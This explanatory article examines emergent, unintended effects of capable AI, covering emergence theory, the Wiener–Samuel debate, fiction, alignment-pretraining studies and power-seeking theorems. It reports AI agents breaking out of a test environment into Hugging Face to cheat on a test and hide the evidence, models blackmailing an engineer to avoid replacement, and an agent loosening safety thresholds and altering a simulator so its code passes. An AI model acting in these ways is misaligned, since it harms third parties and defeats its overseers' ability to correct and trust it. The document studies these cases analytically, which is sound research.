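# Unintended emergent effects of highly capable AI systems on human affairs

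## What emergence and unintended effects mean

An unintended emergent effect of artificial intelligence is an unplanned change in human affairs that results from capable AI systems, or from many people using them at once. Researchers disagree on how far such effects could go. Some fear that one very capable system could escape human control. Others expect institutions and beliefs to change slowly without any AI system directing the change. Still others think ordinary supervision will be enough, as it has been with earlier technologies.

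Part of the disagreement arises because physicists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers mean different things by "emergence". It is easier to start with the AI systems themselves.

### How a frontier model gets its abilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Its developers write only the outline of a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (the weights), and a training program that adjusts those numbers.

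In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives stretches of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the fragment that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 4.6 if it was 1 percent. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of fragments.

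The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grades can come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line and let it repeatedly act, read the result and choose its next action. This makes it an AI agent, a system that plans and acts toward a goal with little human supervision.

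Developers do not write instructions for translating Portuguese or finding a bug at any stage. Training keeps whatever internal mechanisms lower the penalty or raise the score. Developers can see every weight, but they don't learn what the model can do by reading billions of numbers, so they give it tasks to find out. If nobody has thought of a task that uses a particular ability, that ability goes unrecorded until a user discovers it by chance.

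### Weak and strong emergence

The classic statement of emergence is the physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972), which argues that adding enough parts to a system changes it in kind as well as in size. Anderson accepted, as almost all working scientists do, that one set of fundamental laws governs everything, including minds and bodies. But he denied that someone who knows these laws can therefore build up the rest of science from them. He argued that scientists need new laws and concepts at each step up in scale, and that finding them takes as much creativity as the step below did. So he did not regard psychology as applied biology, or biology as applied chemistry.

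Diamond and graphite both consist only of carbon atoms, but diamond is hard and transparent, while graphite is soft and black. No single carbon atom has any of these properties, which come from how the atoms interact. McKenzie (2025) uses this example in *Emergence*, a survey that runs from physics to sociology, and treats such novelty, a property of the whole that the parts lack, as the defining feature of emergence. Emergent properties are often unpredictable, but McKenzie points out that nobody has established unpredictability as either necessary or sufficient for emergence. This matters for AI, where people often say "emergent" when they mean "surprising". A property can be emergent without being surprising, as with the wetness of water, which no single molecule has.

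In an AI system, emergent properties are those that the parts lack and the makers did not specify. The second condition is needed for manufactured things because their makers may intend the whole to do what the parts can't. An engineer, for example, designs a bridge to carry loads that no single girder could.

Philosophers distinguish strong emergence from weak emergence. In strong emergence, the whole affects its parts through a causal power of its own, beyond the parts' effects on one another. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, allowed that this is logically possible but found it "uncomfortably like magic". He also found little sign that science had any use for it, because philosophers who defended it kept citing the same roughly 25-year-old papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry.

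His own definition requires much less. It applies to a system S made of small parts, a rule D that determines how the parts change from one moment to the next, and a property P of the whole system. P is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means running the rule forward step by step and observing the result.

Bedau illustrated this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It has a grid of cells, each alive or dead. Its only rule is that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, although the rule contains nothing about movement. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows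 into spreading debris and gliders. Bedau wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to let the game run.

A language model is a system of this sort. Its output follows entirely from its weights, its input and any random draws the software uses to pick among likely words. The worry about unintended effects requires only that people have to run the model to learn what it does.

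In Bedau's definition of weak emergence, the lack of a short cut for predicting a system's behaviour is a formal fact about the system, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate it. Nobody has proved this about any skill of a language model, and a theory might yet predict such skills from the training recipe. But Bedau also mentions looser versions, including one in which a short cut exists but takes more steps than any human could grasp. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month could not use such a short cut. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is looser still, describing weak emergence simply as unpredictability.

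Many systems produce results that nobody can derive without simulation but that are just noise. To exclude these, the philosopher Nora Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that a weakly emergent state must also be compressible, meaning that some description of it is much shorter than a full list of its details. For example, "it can add" summarizes a vast number of separate answers in three words.

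### Three senses that the debate runs together

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent ability | A skill that a larger or further trained model has and that the results of smaller models did not lead people to expect | A model trained to continue text turns out, at a larger size, to add three-digit numbers |
| Emergent conduct | Behaviour or apparent aims that training produced without anyone intending them | A chatbot trained on users' ratings takes to flattering its users |
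| Collective effect | A result of many AI systems and users acting together that no single one of them intended | Employers who all screen applicants with the same few models turn away the same people everywhere |

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. A sudden jump in arithmetic scores is no reason to think that a model has aims. If the employers in the last row used a well-behaved model whose makers had predicted all its skills, the rejected applicants would be no better off.

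The collective case also differs in who is responsible. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the harms that AI could do to whole societies, sorts five of its six types by what the technology's creators intended and whether it serves those intentions. The remaining type covers harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible. McKenzie places political polarisation, economic instability and misinformation on social media in a similar category, as large systems whose behaviour people fail to anticipate and then find hard to control.

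### Unintended, misaligned, out of control

An effect is unintended when nobody who built, deployed or used the system was trying to cause it. They may still have foreseen it. A company can know that its product will keep some people up late, regret this, and sell the product anyway. Unintended effects can also be welcome.

Steering human affairs means causing a lasting shift in decisions, beliefs or institutions in one direction. It would be steering if doctors across a country came to prescribe differently because they relied on the same few models and those models shared a bias, even if each prescription looked reasonable. A chatbot that gives one patient a wrong dose has caused an accident rather than steered medical practice.

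Misalignment, the most contested of these terms, means that a system acts toward a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intend. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) reports no consensus on a definition. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who traced the failure to people "perhaps inadvertently" giving machines objectives that do not quite match their own. The paper adds that most technical work imagines one person and one machine, and that alignment with a whole society also needs serious thought. This wider question matters because every assistant in a country could serve its own user faithfully and the combined result could still be something that none of those users wanted.

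*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body, describes loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop ...". The word "reliably" matters because stopping a system once does not show that people could do it again.

A proxy objective is a measurable target that developers train a system on as a stand-in for what people want. The next-word penalty and a rater's score are both proxies. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of the danger in proxies long before language models existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six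 months earlier.

### Wiener against Samuel, 1960

The bottle factory was part of a larger argument, which Wiener first gave as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May. He disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and the comforting conclusion that people could therefore step in whenever they liked.

Wiener drew his evidence from checkers. A simple game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to things like the value of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games and works out which weights would best have separated the wins from the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the man who had written it, though it still played the endgame clumsily.

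Wiener's deeper concern was that a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then arrives too late to matter. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator may not know when to use it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. He therefore advised making certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what people actually want, and not just something that resembles it.

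The reply came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program had learned to beat him after, by his own account, only 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that he gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and a redundant, incomplete list of factors that might matter, without saying how much each one counted or whether it helped or hurt. According to his obituary, *Arthur Samuel*, nobody did better work on getting computers to learn from experience between 1949 and the late 1960s.

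So Samuel knew exactly what Wiener was talking about, and he was not persuaded. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote in *Science* that September, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by the programmer's rules. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* restores the phrase "Wiener to the contrary" to his claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or deny that humans have a will.

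Weak emergence resolves that dilemma. Conway put the glider into the Game of Life in the sense that his rule produces it, but somebody had to run the game to find it. Samuel was right if "put in" means "follows from what the programmer wrote", and Wiener had no need to deny that. But Samuel's own program did things he hadn't foreseen, so he was wrong if "put in" means "foreseen by the programmer".

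But the program proves less than Wiener wanted. It learned better weights but kept the aim Samuel had given it, winning at checkers, so it shows emergent ability but not emergent conduct. The bottle factory also has no aims of its own and does what its owner told it to do. In 1952 Wiener had called the dangers of the machine "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", a line that Samuel (1981) quoted with approval in comments on Wiener's work. The two men agreed more than their tone suggests, but they disagreed about whether people would catch a bad instruction in time.

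Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In the 1981 comments, he granted that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information, but still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Two decades without the predicted disasters are some evidence for his view, but mostly about the machines of those decades, which followed rules that a programmer had written out. Samuel's argument depends on those rules, but in a frontier model most of the rules come from training. Whether training can also produce aims that nobody specified is a question of fact that no argument about what goes into a machine can settle.

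### The four steps that the worry needs

For an emergent effect to steer human affairs in a direction nobody chose, four things have to happen.

1. An ability arises that nobody foresaw. In the collective case, what nobody foresaw is a pattern across many systems and users.
2. The system acts on it, or people use it, in a way that nobody intended.
3. The result gains a hold on decisions that matter, such as those of governments, employers, banks, armies or voters.
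4. People fail to correct it, because they do not notice, lack the means, or have come to depend on the thing they would have to switch off.

The whole chain happens only if every step does, so it is less likely than any single step. If each of the four steps had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 41 percent. At 30 percent each, it would be under 1 percent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The steps also share causes. For example, a company in a hurry tests less before release and monitors less closely afterwards.

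Samuel attacked the second step in his reply. Wiener's argument about speed concerns the fourth step, and he reached the third only by imagining learning machines in charge of a push-button war.

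## How the concern differs from stories of machine revolt

Writers had been telling stories of machine revolt for forty years by the time Wiener and Samuel argued over checkers programs. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", manufactured servants revolt and kill most of humanity. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew because it sees their readiness to switch it off as a threat to the mission. Colossus, a defence computer in a 1966 novel and a 1970 film, takes control of the world and offers people a choice between peace under its rule and death. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware, treats humans as a threat and starts a war to exterminate them.

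Stories of machine revolt vary. People who hear that AI could steer human affairs may well picture Skynet, a machine that becomes conscious, turns on its makers and fights them openly. Anger drives the robots of *R.U.R.*, but not HAL or Colossus. Colossus prevents war, as its makers intended, but does so by threatening people with nuclear missiles. Apart from the missiles, it resembles Wiener's example of an automated bottle factory, which is programmed to maximize production and could bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than he can sell. In both cases, the machine pursues the goal it was given, with results its makers did not want.

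### Which parts of the plot the concern needs

Skynet's war starts when it becomes conscious, but none of the four steps toward steering human affairs requires a machine to be conscious. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control only in terms of what humans can do, so humans could lose control of a system that isn't conscious.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival, and found that a considerable share linked loss of control to machines gaining consciousness, sentience or some other mental state. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. That prediction matches Skynet's story, and a reader can reject it without rejecting the rest of the concern.

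The concern does not require malice either. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to an anthill on land that an engineer is about to flood for a hydroelectric project. The engineer has nothing against ants. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, a powerful machine tasked with making paper clips destroys humanity because people keep it from getting more resources. Stuart Russell's worry about mismatched objectives also does not depend on malice.

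Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) gives smaller examples. An agent told to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan. Another might hack an airline's website to book a flight that the site would not allow. The blog calls the gap between what people say and what they mean the "Genie coefficient", after the folk-tale genie who grants a wish to the letter, whereas Samuel's genie stood for magic.

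Sources disagree about what drives harmful AI behavior, if not malice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Schneier's blog describes the agents as trying to do what OpenAI had asked, which was to do well on a test. The UN panel, in a brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, holds that the agents pursued "a goal that developers had not assigned", which was to cheat on the test and hide the evidence. If the blog is right, agents need a better grasp of what people mean, but if the panel is right, greater ability could make things worse, because better planning also helps an agent pursue a bad goal.

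Fiction also often includes a moment of awakening. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), satellites link the world's telephone exchanges, the network becomes a mind, and one day in 1975 every phone rings. This is strong emergence, and nothing in the gradual training of a language model resembles it. Developers may still discover an unexpected skill when they test a finished model, and abilities might climb quickly at a company that used AI systems to build better ones. But either could happen without anything waking up, and AI could slowly change how doctors prescribe or employers hire without any jump in ability.

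AI systems also don't need robot bodies to affect human affairs. Agents act through web browsers and command lines, and people carry out chatbots' advice. Picture editors still use images of robots, however. In an Asia Times essay, Jan Krikke blames films such as *The Terminator* for irrational fear of AI, but the essay appeared under a picture of one of that film's killer robots.

The single villain is the only element of revolt stories that even partly applies to the concern. People who fear that one very capable system could escape control assume that it, or many copies of it, would act toward a common end. Even then, the number of systems involved can be unclear. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* points out that the "1,200 agents" in accounts of the Hugging Face breach need not have been 1,200 separate AI systems. The collective version of the concern has no villain. When many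 employers screen applicants with the same few models, no machine has disobeyed anyone, and people watching for a hostile act would not see one.

Fiction has also explored this concern. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a vast Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. It never turns on them, but they come to worship it, forget how to repair it, and die when it breaks down. In "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm obey so thoroughly that people give up nearly every activity. Both stories are about the last of the four steps, in which people cannot correct a system because they have come to depend on it. In Forster's story, the damage shows only when the Machine fails, whereas an actual system might keep working while people had less and less say in what it did.

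### The dispute over "rogue"

The Hugging Face breach started an argument about whether an AI system can "go rogue". Critics of the phrase say it shifts blame from people to the system. Ahmed (2026), an editor at Fortune, called it the latest metaphor used to explain risk, and said such metaphors may only add to the problem. In his account, the models went well beyond limits that somebody should have set.

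Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, listed what had gone wrong: OpenAI's scoring system let agents improve their results through undesirable actions that nobody noticed, its isolated test environment had holes, and login details were exposed in public. She argued that anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human traits to things that lack them, shields such blunders from scrutiny and even earns OpenAI admiration. According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), ancient Greeks first made the accusation of anthropomorphism against people who gave human features to a god.

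Others object that the language is false. Furze's *Rogue AI* relays complaints by the neuroscientist Anil Seth about an account in which agents "became giddy with excitement" and some of them "died trying". Seth replied that agents have no emotions and cannot die, because they were never alive. A Korea Times column, *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), noted that a scientist could describe a viral infection in equally dramatic terms, since it too involves complex and coordinated activity. But AI models produce language, which makes the drama easier to believe.

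Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, found the same fault in official prose. He compared the definition of AI in the UN panel's preliminary report with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU, and concluded that the new wording makes the people who design and develop these systems less visible. He granted that the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm on page 38. The panel's September brief on the breach is also harder to fault on this point, since it lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, all of which were people's responsibility.

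On the other side, the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Going rogue*, called the breach "the clearest warning shot so far" that AI was approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. Purely technical language also has drawbacks. A Bloomberg columnist, in a piece carried by Mint, warned that jargon can make serious incidents seem inaccessible, but also thought that talk of human motives feeds hype and lets the builders avoid responsibility. Ordinary verbs can be useful here. "The agents looked for the answers" summarizes thousands of commands and gives a reader some idea of what the agents would do next, whether or not they felt anything.

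The same column has the most useful definition of "rogue" in the dispute. It comes from Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers who tracked agents on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud as they probed a map service's defences, apparently to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. She accepts that the word is fuzzy, but roughly, she calls an agent rogue when it acts outside the bounds of its task, often through third-party sites. For example, if she asks an agent for her bank balance and forgets to give it her login details, it should not hack the bank.

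An investigator can apply this test from a record of the agent's actions, without any theory of its mind. The definition is harder to apply when the bounds of a task are unstated, as in the bank example, where the customer never said "don't hack". It also covers actions of very different severity, from an intrusive search for a zoo entrance to a break-in at another company. Going rogue in this sense is not the same as loss of control, because an agent can be rogue for thirty seconds until a person stops it. The definition also leaves out collective effects, which can arise even when every agent stays within its task.

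### The charge that the concern is science fiction

Bareis and colleagues found problems more serious than loose wording in academic papers on existential risk from AI. They reported bold claims with little support and speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points, and they found few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They had searched two large databases of academic publications for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which returned 233 entries. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, 81 remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

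Bareis and colleagues also argue that the story has already distorted policy. In September 2023 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have held companies responsible for catastrophic harms from models that did not yet exist, but the governor vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues want regulators to focus more on how AI is already embedded in society, including dependence on privately held infrastructure and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

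Their review is good evidence that one part of the academic literature is weak. But search terms like "rogue AI" favour the most dramatic papers, and a search of journals will mostly miss the blogs, books and commentaries that, as the three researchers note, dominate this debate. They ran their search in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026. On policy, a speech and a failed bill show that the idea has influence, but not that it kept anyone from regulating something else.

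Krikke traces Western fear of AI to *The Terminator* and to *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war. In Asia, he writes, people usually regard the same technology as a tool. He offers no survey evidence for either claim, and the claim about Asia has become harder to defend. The Chinese government proposed export controls on advanced AI on the same day that Tencent responded to the report about its cloud, and officially cited the risk of AI escaping human control as a reason.

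Krikke's argument about optimisation is better. When AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol, experts called one of its moves beautiful. He argues that the move came from a search through a vast number of possibilities, without insight or intention. He similarly explains the apparent deceptions by the language models of 2024 as unexpected strategies that happen to score well, and he thinks it is a mistake to infer that a model wants power.

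That may be so, but it also fairly describes what Wiener feared. Someone harmed by such a strategy is no better off for learning that the system had no will. Krikke partly accepts this, since he later calls for mandatory outside audits, reports on large training runs and legal liability for developers. His warning about power deserves more attention than his film history. If people believe that AI may get out of control, a few corporations or states can claim that only they are fit to contain it.

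There is some support for the critics' account of where the fear came from. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, and he referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants ban machinery for that reason. But the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. The World Wide Web works, even though Tim Berners-Lee has named the short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" as one of his inspirations for it.

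Readers still have reason to distrust how likely a scenario feels when it comes from fiction. Bostrom has written of a "good story bias", the tendency of fiction to favour events that make a good plot. Correcting for this bias should lower a reader's estimate of how likely a Skynet-like scenario is, and raise it for dull scenarios such as a gradual change in hiring.

### Fiction as a possible cause

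Stories about AI may also affect how AI systems behave. A model's pre-training text includes a great deal of fiction, news and research about AI systems that deceive their makers or resist shutdown. If a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant and puts it in a tense situation, the most likely continuation may be the one that a story would have. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. The behavior would be emergent, since nobody meant the model to learn it, and it would not require any hostility in the model.

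In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled study of the idea. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion fragments of text. One model got ordinary web text. Another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out by a list of blocked terms, which also removed text about hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 percent of machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

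The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The machine-written documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
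|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that chose at random would score 50 percent. So the hostile documents moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance, and only on scenarios they covered. Removing discussion of AI made a clearer difference, of 14 and 18 percentage points. But the filter also removed neutral and friendly discussion, so the result does not show that the hostile part caused the difference. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect.

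Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and handling unsafe requests. Afterwards, the model with the extra hostile documents chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, although hostile text added only late in pre-training did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The good examples had a more lasting effect. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

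These models were small, chose between two written options, and could not have used tools to carry out either one. The team also left out the newer kinds of reinforcement learning that frontier developers use. The experiment does not isolate the effect of fiction, because the added documents included imitation research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction. If text about hostile AI does harm, papers that warn about hostile AI may contribute to it. The team also deliberately tried stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked much less well than plain documents about AI behaviour.

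The AI company Anthropic had more success with stories, on larger models. In its 2025 tests, models inside a fictional company sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. The situations were artificial, and the researchers said they had deliberately limited the models' options and forced a choice between failure and harm (Fortune, 2025). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main problem was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and had hardly covered agents with tools. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on expectations about how an AI behaves that it had learned in pre-training, "most likely" from science fiction.

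Consistent with this, the model in one of their experiments behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it no longer took itself to be the character Anthropic had trained. In another, the team trained a model on stories about admirable AI and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

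The claim became stronger as it was repeated. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* reproduces a post on X in which Anthropic called internet text that portrays AI as evil "the original source of the behavior". Leistner (2026) covered the claim for Euronews under the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, which left out the gap in Anthropic's own training that Kutasov and colleagues had put first. Anthropic has an obvious interest in an explanation that begins with what other people wrote.

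The experiments do not settle whether hostile stories caused the misconduct, because nobody at Anthropic removed those stories and trained the model again. Good stories helped, but they could have done so even if hostile stories were not the cause. Kutasov and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why their methods work. They got a larger improvement from a small set of conversations in which the model advised users on the users' own ethical dilemmas. Training on these conversations, which did not depict a rebellious machine, lowered the misconduct rate across three tests from 22 percent to about 1 percent.

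## The view that a single capable system could escape human direction

The argument that one AI system could escape human direction is older than today's language models. Stephen Omohundro put forward a version in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), as did Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019). Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) restates it as hypotheses and claims, with counter-arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the most pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). These writers stress different points, but the argument rests on four premises.

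1. A system's abilities can outrun what its makers foresee. Bengio starts from the view that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle learn as well as a person does. It would then pull ahead, because it could run many copies of itself and pool what they learned.
2. Training rewards a proxy objective, because developers cannot write down everything people care about. A system can then satisfy what Bengio calls "the letter of the law" and miss its spirit.
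3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and hard to reach once someone has switched the system off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful.
4. Greater ability makes a wrong goal more harmful. Bengio's comparison is with corporations, which have the goal of maximizing profit within the law. The more powerful a corporation is, the more loopholes it finds, and it may lobby to change the law itself.

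If all four hold, a capable enough system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and keep people from stopping it, even though nobody asked it to do either. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) quotes an example from Russell's book. People ask a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs. A weak program given the same instruction would have produced a list of useless compounds.

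### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The second premise can matter even though employers routinely use imperfect measures, usually without serious consequences. Suppose people value three things, a, b and c, and the total value is a × b × c. Nine units of effort can be divided among them. The developer can measure only a and b, so it trains the system on a × b.

| a | b | c | Score (a × b) | Real value (a × b × c) |
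|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 20.25 | 0 |

The even split is best for people. A system that starts from the first row does good work at first, and anyone who checked on it then would conclude that the proxy was fine. After the even split, the score rises only as c falls. By the end, the score has risen from 9 to 20.25 and the real value has fallen from 27 to zero.

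In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a system whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about, with limited resources forcing trade-offs among them. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. One of their examples is a recommendation feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the designers reward only the first two, overall value rises at first, levels off, and eventually drops below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers pick.

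Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster. If people valued a × b + c, the last row of the table would be worth 20.25 to them, the most that nine units can produce. The harm in the table comes from the multiplication, which makes c indispensable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also have a stronger theorem, in which value can fall without limit, but it needs two further conditions: pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute must have a long way to fall. So the second premise is alarming only if objectives leave out things that people cannot do without, such as breathable air. People could do without much of what a software company forgets to measure.

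In their model, people can remedy this by replacing the objective at regular intervals, each time rewarding whatever matters most at that point. This reliably improves the outcome as long as some things matter more than others and the system does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. In the table, someone who stepped in at the third row and added c to the score would keep the 27. But the remedy works only while the system lets people change its objective, which the third premise puts in doubt.

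A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal earns a large reward but then commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state. The faulty proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward for waiting at a stepping stone on the way. If, for example, the goal gives a reward of 100 and the stay lasts 99 steps with no reward, pursuing the goal earns an average of 1 per step. Waiting at the stepping stone earns 5 per step, so the agent never leaves it. If the stepping stone were money or computing power, a small error in the reward would produce a system that accumulates it for its own sake.

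### How much would designers have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how good a proxy would have to be when designers fix a system's objective in advance and base it only on outcomes. Rewarding outcomes could let a system cure cancer even though no one knows how to, but it also leaves the choice of method to the system.

In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted.

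Designers can forbid this trick once they have thought of it, but the theorem concerns all the ones they have not anticipated. It sets a minimum on how much information about people's real preferences a safe objective must contain. Roughly, the minimum is the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes needed in case the first ones prove unattainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that designers might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes, which is infeasible.

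The result depends heavily on the inputs. If safe performance is set at 0.5, the performance of a system optimizing an arbitrary goal at 0.001, and the chance that any given outcome is attainable at one in a billion, the formula gives about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A frontier model is trained on far more text than that, although much of the text has nothing to do with what people want.

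The basic theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives the system no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equally good ones, and argue that the requirement is still out of reach. But they still assume that the system can't learn about one group from another, and language models plainly do some of that. Their other main result is more encouraging. If designers limit a system's capability by the right amount, even a system with a crude proxy can do better than no system, which matches the top half of the table above.

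### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the third premise into mathematical form. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward, and it always follows the best possible plan for collecting reward. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the total reward from following the best plan starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over many possible ways of assigning rewards to states. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight each step gets relative to the step before it, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

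Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, where the average reward is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has more power in this sense, because it has more options. It picks the better state, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3.

If an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to those states in 24 different orders. Shutdown gets the top reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best plan avoids it. Turner and colleagues' main result extends this counting argument. They proved that whenever one choice leaves open a copy of every option that another does, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as the second. In the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards make it best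 to stay away from the ghosts, even if those rewards are unrelated to the game's score.

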